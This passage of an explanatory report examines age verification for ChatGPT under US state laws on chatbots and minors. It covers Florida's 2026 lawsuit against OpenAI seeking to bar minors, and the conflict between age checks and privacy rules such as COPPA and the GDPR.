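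None of these suits concerns ChatGPT, but those against Walmart and OnlyFans show that a business can be sued over its users' faces even if another company runs the check. If OpenAI were sued in Illinois, its statement that it never receives the selfie would help its defence but might not end the case.

### State laws on chatbots and minors

More than 25 US states had passed age-verification laws for online services by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Juggle Verifying Kids’ Ages With Privacy Restrictions* (2026). Most of these laws require "commercially reasonable" methods instead of naming a technology. Heidi Tandy, a lawyer quoted in the article, said a method doesn't have to be perfect to meet that standard.

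Laws written for chatbots don't necessarily require an age check. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content. The law doesn't require a selfie or an ID. OpenAI could have met these duties without predicting anyone's age by applying them to users who say they are under 18, though it would have missed teenagers who lie about their age.

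New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages, so operators don't need to know anyone's age to comply. They must remind all users that they aren't talking to a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion under such laws is debatable, since many people use it only for work or study.

More states are passing laws on how conversational AI treats users. CaraComp's *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a blog post by a face recognition company, put the number of states with such laws at more than a dozen in October.

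### Florida's attempt to bar minors from ChatGPT

Florida wants a court to go further than these laws. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the state court for Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence, deceptive trade practices and breaches of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

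Florida's complaint alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. This is too strong, because OpenAI had begun predicting the ages of free users more than four months earlier. The claim is easier to defend if Florida means that most users never have to prove their age.

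The case was in federal court for part of the summer, and a federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. He wants the court to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without safeguards such as a parent's consent, Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The motion also covers matters unrelated to age, including the development of new models. CaraComp had found no reports of a ruling by 3 October.

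An order like this would make mistakes about age much more serious for adults. At present, an adult in Florida whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager loses some content and features. If the court barred minors from ChatGPT, the same adult could lose access altogether until they passed a check, and adults without a valid ID would be most at risk. Depending on how the court worded the order, OpenAI might also decide to check every adult in the state, not only those it has flagged.

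### Why stronger checks conflict with privacy law

Florida's two requests about children are hard to meet at the same time. To keep out a 12-year-old who claims to be 30, OpenAI needs some evidence of the child's age. If it asks for a selfie, OpenAI or Persona collects data from a child under 13, possibly before a parent has consented.

Age checks can conflict with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that generally requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects data from a child under 13. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has argued for an exception for data that a company uses only to check age and then promptly deletes. In January 2026 he said the commission was working on a policy statement and might amend its rules, according to Bloomberg Government.

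The same conflict exists within the GDPR. The Garante based its finding against OpenAI partly on Article 25, which requires companies to build privacy into their products, including through data minimisation, or collecting no more data than necessary. The Garante used this article to fault OpenAI for not checking ages, even though most age checks collect more data.

OpenAI's system spares most adults from having to show Persona a face or an ID, but it does this by analysing how everyone uses ChatGPT. Jessica Lipson, a lawyer speaking to Bloomberg Government about such monitoring in general, called it "a ton of profiling of children" and expected regulators to ask what companies do with the results.

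Deleting the images makes it harder for OpenAI to prove to a regulator that it checked someone's age properly. A stored passport photo would be the best evidence, but keeping it would expose the user to theft and could break the limits on retention. OpenAI could instead keep the date, the method and whether the person passed, which would show that a check took place without keeping an image of the person's face or document.
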